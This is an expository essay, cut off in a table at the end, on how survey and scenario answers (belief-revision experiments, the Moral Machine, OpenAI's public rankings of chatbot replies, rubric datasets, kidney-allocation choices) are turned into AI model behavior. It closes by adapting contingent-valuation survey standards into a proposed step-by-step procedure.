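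Many of the "extra" changes in that experiment also follow from the explanation. Participants learned that orange juice had not given Tom energy, and that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. If Tom has such a disorder, cola won't give him energy either. A sensible person would then change both statements about Tom and leave Sarah's alone. That makes two changes, close to the average of 2.14. The researchers counted this as non-minimal because one change would have removed the original contradiction, but two may be the minimum given everything participants had learned.

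#### Nine answers from each person

The published statistics also overstate the amount of evidence. For the first experiment, Vasileiou and colleagues report a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no preference. But even if all 62 participants had leaned the same way, a sign test that counts each person once would give about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The published figure matches a calculation that treats the 499 answers as coming from 499 independent people:

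z = (416 − 83) ÷ √499 ≈ 14.9

The second experiment's figure fits the same calculation. The third experiment's figure doesn't, but it is about 10⁻⁵², which is also far too small for a test that counts each of 60 people once.

People who tend to blame rules will probably do so in several of their nine answers, so nine answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from nine people. In the worst case, where each person's later answers add nothing to the first, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points instead of 3 for the first experiment, and about 12 instead of 4 for the third. Both experiments would still show a majority. Politzer and Carles avoided the problem by also comparing each person's choices: 63 of 75 students chose doubt more often than denial, and only 3 did the opposite.

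All three experiments adapt the same nine scenarios, and the researchers chose highly plausible rules with familiar exceptions, such as a match that won't light because it is wet. Testing more people on these scenarios won't show what people do with rules that have few exceptions.

An even split is also a poor comparison for the experiment with specific cases. The simplest problems there contained six statements, and a participant could restore consistency by changing one or both of two particular statements, with or without any of the other four. Of the 48 possible sets of changes, 46 are non-minimal, so someone picking a set at random would make a non-minimal change 96% of the time. Participants did so 72% of the time, so by that standard they kept their changes fairly small.

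### Is an exception a large change or a small one?

Vasileiou and colleagues count a changed rule as non-minimal because a rule contains more information than a statement about one person. They acknowledge that this is not the classical definition, and that kernel revision treats rejecting the rule and rejecting the particular belief as equally valid. The 2024 paper had said that minimal change required rejecting only the particular belief. Under the theories that represent beliefs as a picture of the world, giving up the rule is the smaller change. Giving up the rule can therefore count as too large a change, an acceptable one or the smallest possible, depending on the theory.

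Vasileiou and Yeoh's own measure of change gives a more surprising result. It looks at statements about particular people and divides the number a person starts or stops believing by the number she believed before or after the revision:

Change = statements gained or lost ÷ all statements believed before or after

In their example, someone believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. She infers that both have insomnia, which gives her four beliefs about them. Then she learns that Charlie does not have insomnia. The table shows the measure for three ways of accepting this, leaving aside any explanation.

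| Revision | No longer believed | Newly believed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt Charlie from the rule | Charlie has insomnia | Charlie does not have insomnia | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| Drop the rule for everyone | Charlie has insomnia; Diana has insomnia | Charlie does not have insomnia | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| Keep the rule and deny that Charlie is worried | Charlie is worried; Charlie has insomnia | Charlie is not worried; Charlie does not have insomnia | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 |

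Exempting Charlie from the rule is the smallest change, and denying that Charlie is worried is the largest. Yet the first two experiments classified an exception as non-minimal and a denial as minimal. Vasileiou and Yeoh themselves call exempting only Charlie the minimal revision when they compare it with dropping the rule for Diana as well.

A defender of their coding could reply that a real exception applies to a type of person, not just to Charlie. If the exception is for people with coping strategies, and you don't know whether Diana has any, you can no longer deduce that she has insomnia. Nor can you deduce it for any other worried person whose coping strategies you know nothing about. Such an exception could eliminate as many predictions as dropping the rule would.

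But people don't usually reason so strictly. They treat everyday rules as true of the normal case, so they expect a worried person to have insomnia until they learn something unusual about her. Someone who adds an exception and now expects 80% of worried people to have trouble concentrating, down from 85%, has hardly changed her view. Adding an exception to rules like those in the experiments is therefore usually a small change. It is a large one when the exception turns out to be common, or when the rule was supposed to have no exceptions.

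Researchers could measure how much people revise a rule by asking them, before and after the contradiction, how likely the next worried person is to have trouble concentrating. The existing coding doesn't measure this, because it groups people who altered a rule with people who discarded it. The first two experiments support the claim that people would rather qualify an everyday rule than deny a particular statement, but not the claim that they prefer large revisions to small ones.

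### Predicting what a user will believe

A developer might use such findings to predict how a user's beliefs will change. A tutoring system, for instance, has to estimate what a student now believes to decide what to explain next. Vasileiou and Yeoh note that most systems of this kind assume users will change their beliefs as little as possible. If users don't, the system will misjudge what they believe.

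For this purpose, human answers are the right kind of evidence, even if people reason badly. A student who draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment still believes it, and a tutor that assumes she reasoned correctly will explain the wrong thing.

The vignettes still need to resemble the user's situation. Elio and Pelletier point out that their participants' "beliefs" were sentences they had been told to accept, which isn't the same as believing them. A user may have held a belief for years and have reasons for it that no vignette mentions. The system also needs information about how plausible she finds the rule. Always predicting that people will change the rule would have been right about 83% of the time in the first 2025 experiment, but only 44% for Politzer and Carles's plausible rules.

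Developers could run a direct test by asking users about a topic, telling them something true and surprising, and asking about the topic again a week later. They could then compare the predictions that users will reject the new information, add an exception, abandon the rule or give up the particular belief. They should score these predictions on people and topics they did not use to build the system. It matters here too whether someone alters a rule or discards it. If a student has added an exception for wet matches and the tutor deletes the whole rule from its record of her beliefs, it will wrongly predict that she no longer expects a dry match to light.

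### Deciding what a system should believe

A developer could also use human patterns to decide how a system should revise its own beliefs. The developer would then need a reason to think that people revise their beliefs well. How people revise their beliefs doesn't by itself establish how a system should, just as a preference about whom a car should spare doesn't by itself establish what the car ought to do.

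Pelletier and Elio argue that theories of default reasoning, which draws conclusions from rules that usually hold, should take account of human data. In *What should default reasoning be, by default?*, they observe that AI researchers cite human skill at such reasoning as their motivation but then rely on their own intuitions about the right answers. In *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, Ford (2005) reports Pelletier and Elio's stronger claim that the correct answers are the ones ordinary people as a whole would give, because there is no external standard for what follows from "usually".

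Ford agrees that researchers should study people but rejects that standard. In a classic problem, all penguins are birds, birds usually fly, penguins usually don't, and Tweety is a penguin. AI researchers expect the answer that Tweety doesn't fly, because information about the narrower group should override information about the wider one. When Ford and a colleague used unfamiliar plants and animals, so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about penguins, only 7 of 19 participants in one study and 2 of 12 in another gave the expected answer.

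Pelletier and Elio could reply that the expected answer is just a researcher's intuition, so people who depart from it haven't made a mistake. That objection holds for the raw scores but not for some of the reasoning Ford recorded, in which participants forgot statements, counted arguments that weren't there, or favored one side because it contained the word "all". They would presumably withdraw an answer if they discovered they had forgotten a statement, so a system shouldn't copy that answer.

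Ford would instead learn from people who reason soundly. She asked participants two short logic questions. One said that all of Jim's friends are Tom's friends and that Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends, and asked whether it was possible that none of Jim's friends are Fred's friends. (It is, since Jim's friends may be the exceptions.) Only 4 of 17 undergraduates got both questions right, compared with 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics. Those who got both right then judged conflicts by the strength of the competing arguments, while the others were inconsistent. The groups were small, but selecting people for sound reasoning at least gives the developer a reason to follow them that a majority alone doesn't provide.

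Beliefs also have an advantage over moral judgments because developers can often check whether they are true. A developer can give a system thousands of past contradictions, let it revise its beliefs, and measure how often the revised beliefs are correct. If copying people improves accuracy in a given field, that gives the developer the further argument it needs. If another method is more accurate, human preferences don't justify copying people instead.

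The best revision will depend on details the vignettes leave out. Suppose a system is 95% sure that Alice is worried, and 80% of people who aren't worried concentrate well. It then learns that she is concentrating well. If 20% of worried people can do that, the probability that Alice is worried is:

(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

The system should probably keep that belief and treat her as an exception. If only 1% of worried people can concentrate well, the same calculation gives 0.19, and the system should doubt that she was worried. A fixed preference for changing either rules or particular beliefs would be wrong in one of these cases. Politzer and Carles's participants were right to doubt the particular belief more often when the rule was plausible, and a system might usefully copy that sensitivity.

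Some rules should hardly ever give way. Elio and Pelletier mention databases with rules such as that a manager earns more than the people she manages. If a new entry breaks this rule, the likeliest explanation may be a typing error, and a payroll system that dropped the rule whenever an entry broke it would stop catching such errors. The 2025 experiments used everyday rules, so their results don't show how to handle a case like this, though the participants might well have suspected a typing error too.

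Vasileiou and colleagues are mainly thinking of systems that work with people, and they say in the 2024 paper that their method is not meant to replace existing ones. But even a system that works with people has to keep its own beliefs separate from its predictions about theirs. Suppose an assistant learns that Alice is concentrating well and finds good evidence that the report that she was worried was about a different Alice. It should stop believing that she is worried. It should also expect that a user who hears only that Alice is concentrating well may conclude that she copes well with stress, so it needs to tell the user about the mix-up.

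## Turning answers into model behavior: scores, rubrics and written rules

People who answer a survey rarely see how their answers influence an AI system. Researchers have mostly turned the Moral Machine data into a score, while OpenAI has used people's rankings of chatbot replies to revise a set of written rules.

### Measuring a model's distance from the average person

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put car dilemmas like the Moral Machine's to 75 configurations of language models. The smallest had 0.27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and the largest had a trillion. Each model answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto used the answers to calculate the model's AMCE for each of the nine Moral Machine dimensions, then compared these with the human AMCEs:

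distance = √[ (model's AMCE for age − human AMCE for age)² + the same for the other eight dimensions ]

This is the usual formula for straight-line distance, extended to nine dimensions. A model whose AMCEs all equal the human ones has a distance of 0. Because the formula squares each gap, a preference that is too strong counts the same as one that is too weak by the same amount.

Larger models were closer to people. Distance was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21% less distant. The fitted line puts a typical model with a billion parameters at a distance of about 1.39 and one with a trillion at about 0.71, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size explains only half of the variation between models. Small models that reasoned at length before answering were closer than other small models, but this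 advantage disappeared at roughly 500 billion parameters.

Takemoto describes the trend as an improvement in moral alignment. To see what the score rewards, consider a model that matches people on seven dimensions but ignores gender and status. The human AMCEs are about 0.1 for gender and 0.3 for status, according to the rounded figures in Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. (One passage there gives 0.3 for gender, which would make the result 0.42.) The model's own AMCEs on these two dimensions are 0, so:

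distance = √(0.1² + 0.3²) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32

By this measure, the model is therefore worse aligned than one that favors women and executives exactly as the website's visitors did. Yet most people in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted cars to ignore gender and social status when given that option. The table gives the distance for this model and three others, each of which matches people on every dimension not mentioned.

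| Invented model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Favors high-status people twice as strongly as visitors did | 0.30 |
| Ignores gender and status | 0.32 |
| Always spares humans over pets | 0.40 |
| Ignores age, gender, status and fitness | 0.62 |

A model that doubled people's preference for executives would be slightly closer to human preferences overall than one that ignored gender and status. A model that followed the German rule against using personal features would be almost as far from human preferences as a typical trillion-parameter model.

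The result for pets comes from treating a population's average as the target for a single system. The human AMCE for species is about 0.6, so visitors spared the humans in 80% of those dilemmas. To get a perfect score, a model has to kill people to save pets one time in five. Some visitors may have clicked carelessly, others may have cared more about the traffic light, and a few may have preferred the pets, but probably none of them wanted a car to choose the pets one time in five.

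Suppose a typical trillion-parameter model matches people on gender and status, and its distance of 0.71 comes entirely from other dimensions. If its developer trains it to ignore gender and status, the distance rises to √(0.71² + 0.10) = 0.78, which is typical of a model with about 400 billion parameters. By this measure, removing two preferences that most people reject would have the same effect as cutting the model's size by more than half.

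The score measures how closely a model's trade-offs resemble the average trade-offs of self-selected visitors who had only two options. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) similarly argues that such benchmarks can only measure how people label dilemmas on average. Takemoto accepts that the distance is measured from this mostly Western set of preferences, not from a universal moral standard, and that nobody has tested whether a smaller distance means better judgment in practice.

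A researcher can still use the comparison to notice odd behavior, but the nine separate AMCEs are better for this than the total. Ahmad and Takemoto found that early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers over pedestrians (an AMCE of −0.7), while a later version strongly favored pedestrians (0.7). The human value is 0.1 in favor of pedestrians, so the reversal only reduced the gap between the model and humans from 0.8 to 0.6. Someone who looked only at the total might not notice the reversal.

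The score also leaves out models' refusals to choose. The study that introduced it, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), told models to pick "Case 1" or "Case 2" and excluded replies that picked neither. This removed about 5% of GPT-4's replies and 20% of those from a small version of Llama 2. A larger version almost never picked a case, so Takemoto omitted it. This method would exclude the reply "the car should not choose by social status", even though many people give that answer when a survey allows it.

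Researchers can replace the worldwide average with a country's own answers, as *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) does for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The audit adapts the car dilemmas to high-stakes but nonfatal choices by robots. It takes its human scores from the Moral Machine's website, where Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more people and the United States scores 0.68. The website's scale runs from the weakest preference among 117 countries to the strongest, so 0.00 means that Japan's preference was the weakest, not that Japanese respondents were indifferent to how many people were spared. A developer who used 0.00 as an absolute target could build a robot that is as likely to help one person as five.

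### How OpenAI used public rankings to revise its rules

OpenAI calls its published specification for model behavior the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, reviewed invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. A model wrote three of the replies to represent different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

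OpenAI had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same replies according to the Spec, which the participants never read. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% could overstate how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. OpenAI notes that it had already trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, which probably affects how the ranker interprets the rules. The ranker may agree with people partly because it has learned what they usually like. OpenAI could check this by having the ranker judge the replies without the Spec. If agreement fell only to 75%, the Spec would account for five of the 80 points.

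Researchers then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher could infer from one conversation that people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. The second method wouldn't work with a million participants, though, because a researcher couldn't read all their explanations.

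OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, quotes one change OpenAI adopted. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, including a specific politician, party or campaign.

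OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted models to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI considered the risk of mass individual targeting too great. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fit its existing intentions but put it off until after more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same decisions.

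OpenAI had reasons to go against the rankings on political targeting. A person comparing two campaign messages can judge which is more useful, but can't see what happens when a model writes a different message for every voter. Still, the company decided which public preferences to follow, and the participants had no vote. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that a broad group of staff approves the final changes. It also says OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment, but does not report a second round of public input on the Spec.

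OpenAI lists these limits of the 2025 study:

- The sample was small compared with the world's population, and everyone in it had to read English.
- OpenAI selected the prompts, which shaped the feedback.
- The Spec leaves room for interpretation, so no ranker can apply it objectively, and a different underlying model might rank the replies differently.
- Staff who know what OpenAI intended by each rule can't check hundreds of thousands of rankings.
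- People may find a heavily automated process hard to understand and therefore less legitimate.
- Participants never saw the final proposals, so OpenAI may have misread what they wanted.
- Participants disagreed with one another, and on some subjects no single default will satisfy everyone.
- The replies predate a change in how OpenAI's models handle risky requests.
- Participants judged each case in isolation. For example, they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

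OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, which seems the easiest problem to fix. Someone may rank a speech for a named politician first because they like the writing, or because they think models should write such speeches for anyone. Only the second reason supports the new rule. OpenAI could have asked participants whether they supported it, since 685 of them later returned for a follow-up study on a different question.

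### Asking people for criteria

That follow-up was part of CoVal, a dataset of the criteria people use to judge chatbot replies, built from the same public input (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). A list of such criteria is called a rubric. After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants had seen six criteria that a good reply might meet. They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

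Some criteria in the full rubrics conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The researchers therefore also made a shorter version, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. A language model did much of the merging and selecting, with human review.

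Hitzig and colleagues score a reply on a full rubric by adding up the weights of the criteria it meets and dividing by the highest achievable score. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, which limits the effect of having more raters. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. If one of the 16 writes a new criterion and rates it 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. Participants never saw each other's additions, so the other 15 could not object to the new criterion.

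Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 raters, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Each rater ranked three replies to a prompt: the original favorite, a version rewritten to meet more criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two replies had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also averaged all the raters' rankings into one ordering per prompt. Scores from the full rubrics put pairs of replies in the same order as this average 75% of the time, and scores from the short rubrics did so 76% of the time.

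The two figures differ because raters disagree with one another, and averaging hides the disagreement. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the same reply in every pair. A score that always sided with the majority would match the crowd perfectly, yet would be wrong about 30% of individual choices. If it sides with the majority in only 75% of pairs, its accuracy on individual choices is:

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

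Real majorities vary in size, but this is close to what the researchers found. Some of the disagreement probably comes from people who would answer differently on another day, and this inconsistency also limits how well any score can predict single answers.

The 75% matters more to a developer choosing one default for everybody, and the 60% to one predicting what a particular user wants. Even a default that perfectly matched the majority's preferences would give the minority replies they like less.

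On the original replies, which participants had seen before writing their criteria, the scores matched the crowd's ordering only 61% of the time with the full rubrics and 58% with the short ones. This is harder to explain, because scores usually do better on the data that produced them. Hitzig and colleagues say the two results aren't directly comparable because the original replies had a wider range of scores. But they also found that large differences in score predict preferences better than small ones, so a wider range should have made the original replies easier to order.

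Raters may simply have liked polished rewrites better than the original, and the rewrites may have happened to meet more criteria. Comparing the scores with a much cruder predictor, such as reply length, would help show how much the criteria contribute. More people may also have ranked each prompt in the follow-up, which would make the crowd's ordering steadier.

The main advantage of a rubric is that people can read it and find its mistakes. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short rubric for this prompt includes criteria for avoiding personal opinions and for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These criteria partly conflict, although the short rubrics are supposed to contain only compatible ones. GPT-5-Chat also gets credit for the affirmation in the published scores, even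 though its reply leaves a blank for the parent to fill in the family's belief.

A reader who objects to a criterion can remove it and recalculate the score. A developer can do the same with Takemoto's distance. If she decides gender and status should not count, she can leave those two dimensions out of the sum, and the model that ignores them will score a perfect 0. She then has to defend that decision, but other people can see that she made it.

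### Asking people for reasons and principles

Rankings often fit several explanations. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the model says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. An annotator preferred the second reply and wrote that the first seemed snarky and dismissive. From the ranking alone, a developer might infer that people want detailed replies, because the second is also longer and more precise.

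Bell and colleagues built a method that turns such explanations into a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a model. A language model rewrites each explanation as a general principle, software groups similar principles, and the model summarizes each group. The researchers then keep the principles that best predict people's choices.

They add principles from people who described, before using any model, how an AI system should behave. Comparisons between replies are a poor source of some principles, because people rarely complain about problems that current models no longer cause. An annotator who never sees a model leak private information has no reason to say that it shouldn't.

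Survey participants strongly preferred this constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone. But the new constitution used explanations and also included the general statements, so the preference doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Participants also judged only the text of the constitutions, rather than the behavior of models trained on them. When the researchers trained a model on each constitution, the two models performed about equally on standard benchmarks, but the one trained on the new constitution put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

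General statements can be ambiguous too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed 1,500 descriptions of ideal AI behavior from PRISM, the survey that also supplied Bell and colleagues' general statements. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But some people who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A rule to "be truthful" in a constitution would match all of these requests as worded, but the developer would still have to decide whose meaning the model should follow.

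People also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, a distinction that a choice between two replies can't record. However, the answers averaged only 40 words, so they probably show what came to mind first. Interpreting them also takes judgment, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

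Another approach is to let people vote on principles directly, which OpenAI's participants could not do. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans on Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's. A model trained on these principles showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and performed its tasks equally well. But the training process still determined what each principle required in a particular conversation.

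| What people provide | Example | What the developer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between outcomes | Moral Machine | Whether people want a feature to count at all |
| Rankings of replies | OpenAI's 2025 study | What they liked about a reply, and what rule follows |
| Rated criteria | CoVal | How to resolve conflicts between criteria |
| Reasons for a choice | Bell and colleagues | How widely each reason applies |
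| Votes on principles | Huang and colleagues | What a principle requires in a particular case |

The reasons people give for their answers still need interpretation. Someone who says a car should spare a child "because she has more life ahead" may not have considered whether a healthy 60-year-old should come before a 30-year-old with a terminal illness. A developer who turned that reason into a rule would have to test it by asking people about such cases, again using vignettes.

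### When people would rather not choose

Some people have a reason to choose neither option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares how people and language models respond when they can flip a coin to decide which of two patients receives a kidney. People used the coin across most pairs of patients, while the models almost always picked a patient. The researchers also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Models still rarely chose these, though the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

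The researchers then trained four open models on decisions by 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and 10 for testing. With the coin available, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. A decision tree, a much simpler program, reached 64% when trained on the same data, so a developer who only wanted to predict these choices would gain little from using a language model.

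After training, the models often chose to flip a coin, but apparently in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models did not flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen to. The researchers conclude that training did not teach the models when indecision is appropriate.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models saw descriptions of the patients but not of the person deciding. Suppose that for each pair, a quarter of people choose the coin, and a model chooses it at the same rate. The model matches the population exactly, but its coin flips coincide with a particular person's only by chance. It will miss 75% of people's coin flips, and in 75% of the cases where it chooses the coin, the person will have picked a patient. A fairer test would compare how often people and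 models choose the coin for each type of pair.

The study also treats the models' consistency as a fault. When forced to pick a patient, people went against the majority's choice in 17% of their answers, but no model did so in more than about 6%. One person who answers the same question repeatedly is also fairly consistent, as Boerstler and colleagues found with other kidney patients. In that respect the models are more like a single decided person than a crowd. The study's researchers reply that a hospital would use one system for many decisions, so its answers should reflect the range of views in the population.

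Copying the range of people's answers could lead to strange decisions. If 60% of people would give a kidney to the first of two patients, a system that matched them would choose the first patient 60% of the time and the second 40%. Two identical cases could then end differently, and no one could give the losing patient a reason. The system could instead tell a doctor that opinion is divided 60 to 40.

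People may also choose the coin for different reasons. One person can't decide, while another is sure that a lottery is the fair way to choose between two patients with equal claims. A hospital that accepts the second person's view should hold the lottery, but the first person's hesitation might be a reason to find out more about the patients or pass the decision to a committee. A model that learns only how often people choose the coin gives the hospital no basis for choosing between these responses.

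## Standards for letting scenario data shape model behavior

AI developers have no shared rules for deciding when survey answers are good enough to act on. Environmental economists have had such rules since 1993, when they needed to put a price on damage to places that most people would never visit.

### Pricing an oil spill

The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Fishermen could calculate their losses from the price of fish. Other Americans also lost something if they valued an unspoiled coast they never expected to see. Economists call that kind of value passive-use value. A federal appeals court ruled the same year that the government could claim compensation for such losses if they could be measured reliably.

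Nobody buys or sells passive-use value, so economists measured it with surveys, a method called contingent valuation. A typical survey describes a program that would prevent another spill and asks whether the respondent would pay a certain amount for it. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) recounts that consultants working for Exxon compiled evidence against the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules for assessing damage, responded by appointing a panel that included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

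Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several of the criticisms compelling. In one study, people were willing to pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000. They may have been paying for the "warm glow" of helping and not for the birds. (The survey had also described the two losses as "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" of all the birds, so people may have seen little difference between them.) The panel therefore set conditions, of which these matter most for other kinds of survey:

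- Draw a probability sample, in which chance decides who takes part, and interview people in person if possible.
- Ask people to vote for or against a program at a stated cost, as in a referendum, instead of asking for the most they would pay.
- Describe the program accurately, and remind people what else they could spend the money on and which similar places remain undamaged.
- Offer a "no answer" option, and ask everyone to explain their vote or their refusal to vote.
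- Choose the design that gives the lower value when in doubt.
- Repeat the survey with new samples at different times.
- Publish the exact wording and the rate of nonresponse, and make the data available.

A survey could fail some of these conditions, but many failures, or one serious one, would suggest that it was unreliable. It was up to the designers to show that people understood the task, believed the scenario and gave larger answers for larger losses. Because design can strongly affect the answers, the panel also wanted both sides in a lawsuit to approve the main features in advance where possible.

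A court could use a survey that followed the guidelines as "the starting point" for assessing damages. The two sides would still argue about whether respondents had taken the payment seriously, and a judge or jury would decide.

### Saying you would pay, and paying

Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The stated value averaged 2.60 times the real one, but a few extreme results raised that average, and the median ratio was 1.35. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*. In an interview for Crane (2018), *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, Hu said that stated values are typically about double the real ones.

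Dividing every answer by two would not correct the overstatement, because Murphy and colleagues found that it grows with the amount. Their estimates for small amounts also conflict. Their simplest model implies that people who say about $7 overstate by a factor of 1.84, yet they also report that an answer of $10 needs essentially no correction. They warn that such results will stay sensitive to the choice of model until there is a theory of what causes the bias.

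The bias also depends on what the survey measures. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles on surveys in which people choose between described options. Many of the studies found bias in how often people said they would buy or take part, but not in how they traded one feature against another. Similarly, the Swiss citizenship survey was much better at predicting which applicants voters would favor than how many they would reject.

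What people say they would pay seems to be more biased for goods with a moral side. In one experiment that Haghani and colleagues describe, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The researchers suggested that people enjoy presenting themselves as good, and in a survey they can do so without spending money. They added that people may make real donations partly for the same reason, so even those may not show how much people value the wildlife.

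Several techniques reduce the gap. According to Crane, warning people that respondents tend to exaggerate cut it by 41%, telling them that their answers matter cut it by 95%, and asking how certain they were cut it by 99%. In the second part of their review, also titled *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), Haghani and colleagues recommend always using at least one such technique. But a warning about exaggeration would lower people's answers even if they weren't exaggerating, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the remaining answers are sincere.

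### What changed by 2017

Johnston and colleagues replaced the panel's guidelines with 23 recommendations, after reviewing the research and consulting other specialists. They kept the vote wherever it is a realistic way to make the decision, and they put more weight on consequentiality, respondents' belief that their answers could affect what happens and what they pay. In one field experiment they cite, people answered truthfully only when the payment was binding and they saw more than a weak chance of influencing the decision.

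For the same reason, they dispute how much the evidence on hypothetical bias proves. In many of the experiments, people were told that their answers would have no effect, unlike in a survey about a real policy. Comparisons with actual votes have sometimes found no bias. They are also wary of warnings about exaggeration, because these remind people that the question is hypothetical.

The guidelines no longer require personal interviews, because people may try to please the interviewer, and don't always require a "no answer" option. In the valuation studies they cite, most people who would have chosen that option voted "no" when it was missing, so the results hardly changed.

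Johnston and colleagues are also less willing than the panel to reject a survey for failing one test. They recommend running several tests and judging the survey on the weight of the evidence, because people also break many of the rules of consistent choice when they spend real money.

### What carries over to moral choices

The panel allowed surveys because passive-use losses can hardly be observed in behavior. A driverless car's choice between two victims raises the same problem, so it makes sense for moral surveys to adopt the panel's standards on burden of proof, published wording, follow-up questions and advance agreement on design.

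The 2017 reason for dropping the "no answer" option does not apply to scenarios such as choosing whether to spare a man or a woman. In a valuation survey, an unsure respondent can reasonably answer "no", which means keeping things as they are. These scenarios have no equivalent answer, so an unsure respondent has to choose whom to spare.

The rule about leaning towards the lower value doesn't apply either, because we don't know in which direction moral surveys err. The gap between words and actions ran in opposite directions in the mouse experiment and the orphanage meals study. A respondent who recommends a rule for other people's cars also gives up nothing by answering. A company can truthfully say that the answers will influence its rules, but if respondents sacrifice nothing, this also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

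Larger losses don't always call for different moral answers. Someone who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 is probably not valuing the birds, but someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five may be consistent in thinking it is also wrong to kill one to save fifty. A researcher can still vary the numbers between groups of respondents, but has to ask people for their reasons before treating answers that don't change with the numbers as a mistake.

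The largest difference is legal. A court had already decided that passive-use losses count, and a judge would hear an opponent's criticism of any survey. A developer usually has no law that gives authority to public preferences and no opponent with a right to object.

### A procedure in ten steps

The table adapts these rules to surveys that developers might use to shape a model's behavior. Its last column gives the source of each step. The order and most of the failure signals are new proposals.

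| Step | Reason | Failure signal | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the authority claimed for the answers | Answers can forecast a reaction well and still be poor moral evidence | No possible result would change the decision | New |
| 2. Remove questions that law, rights or facts settle | A majority can't make discrimination lawful or a false claim true | The developer would have to reject one of the possible results however many people chose it | Paulo and colleagues for rights; the rest is new |
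| 3. Offer an option to disregard each feature | People may think a feature should not count | Most people disregard a feature that seemed to matter under forced choice | Arrow and colleagues; Bigman and Gray |
| 4. Repeat under a second format and a reversed frame | The questionnaire may have produced the result | The majority reverses | Ghafouri and colleagues |
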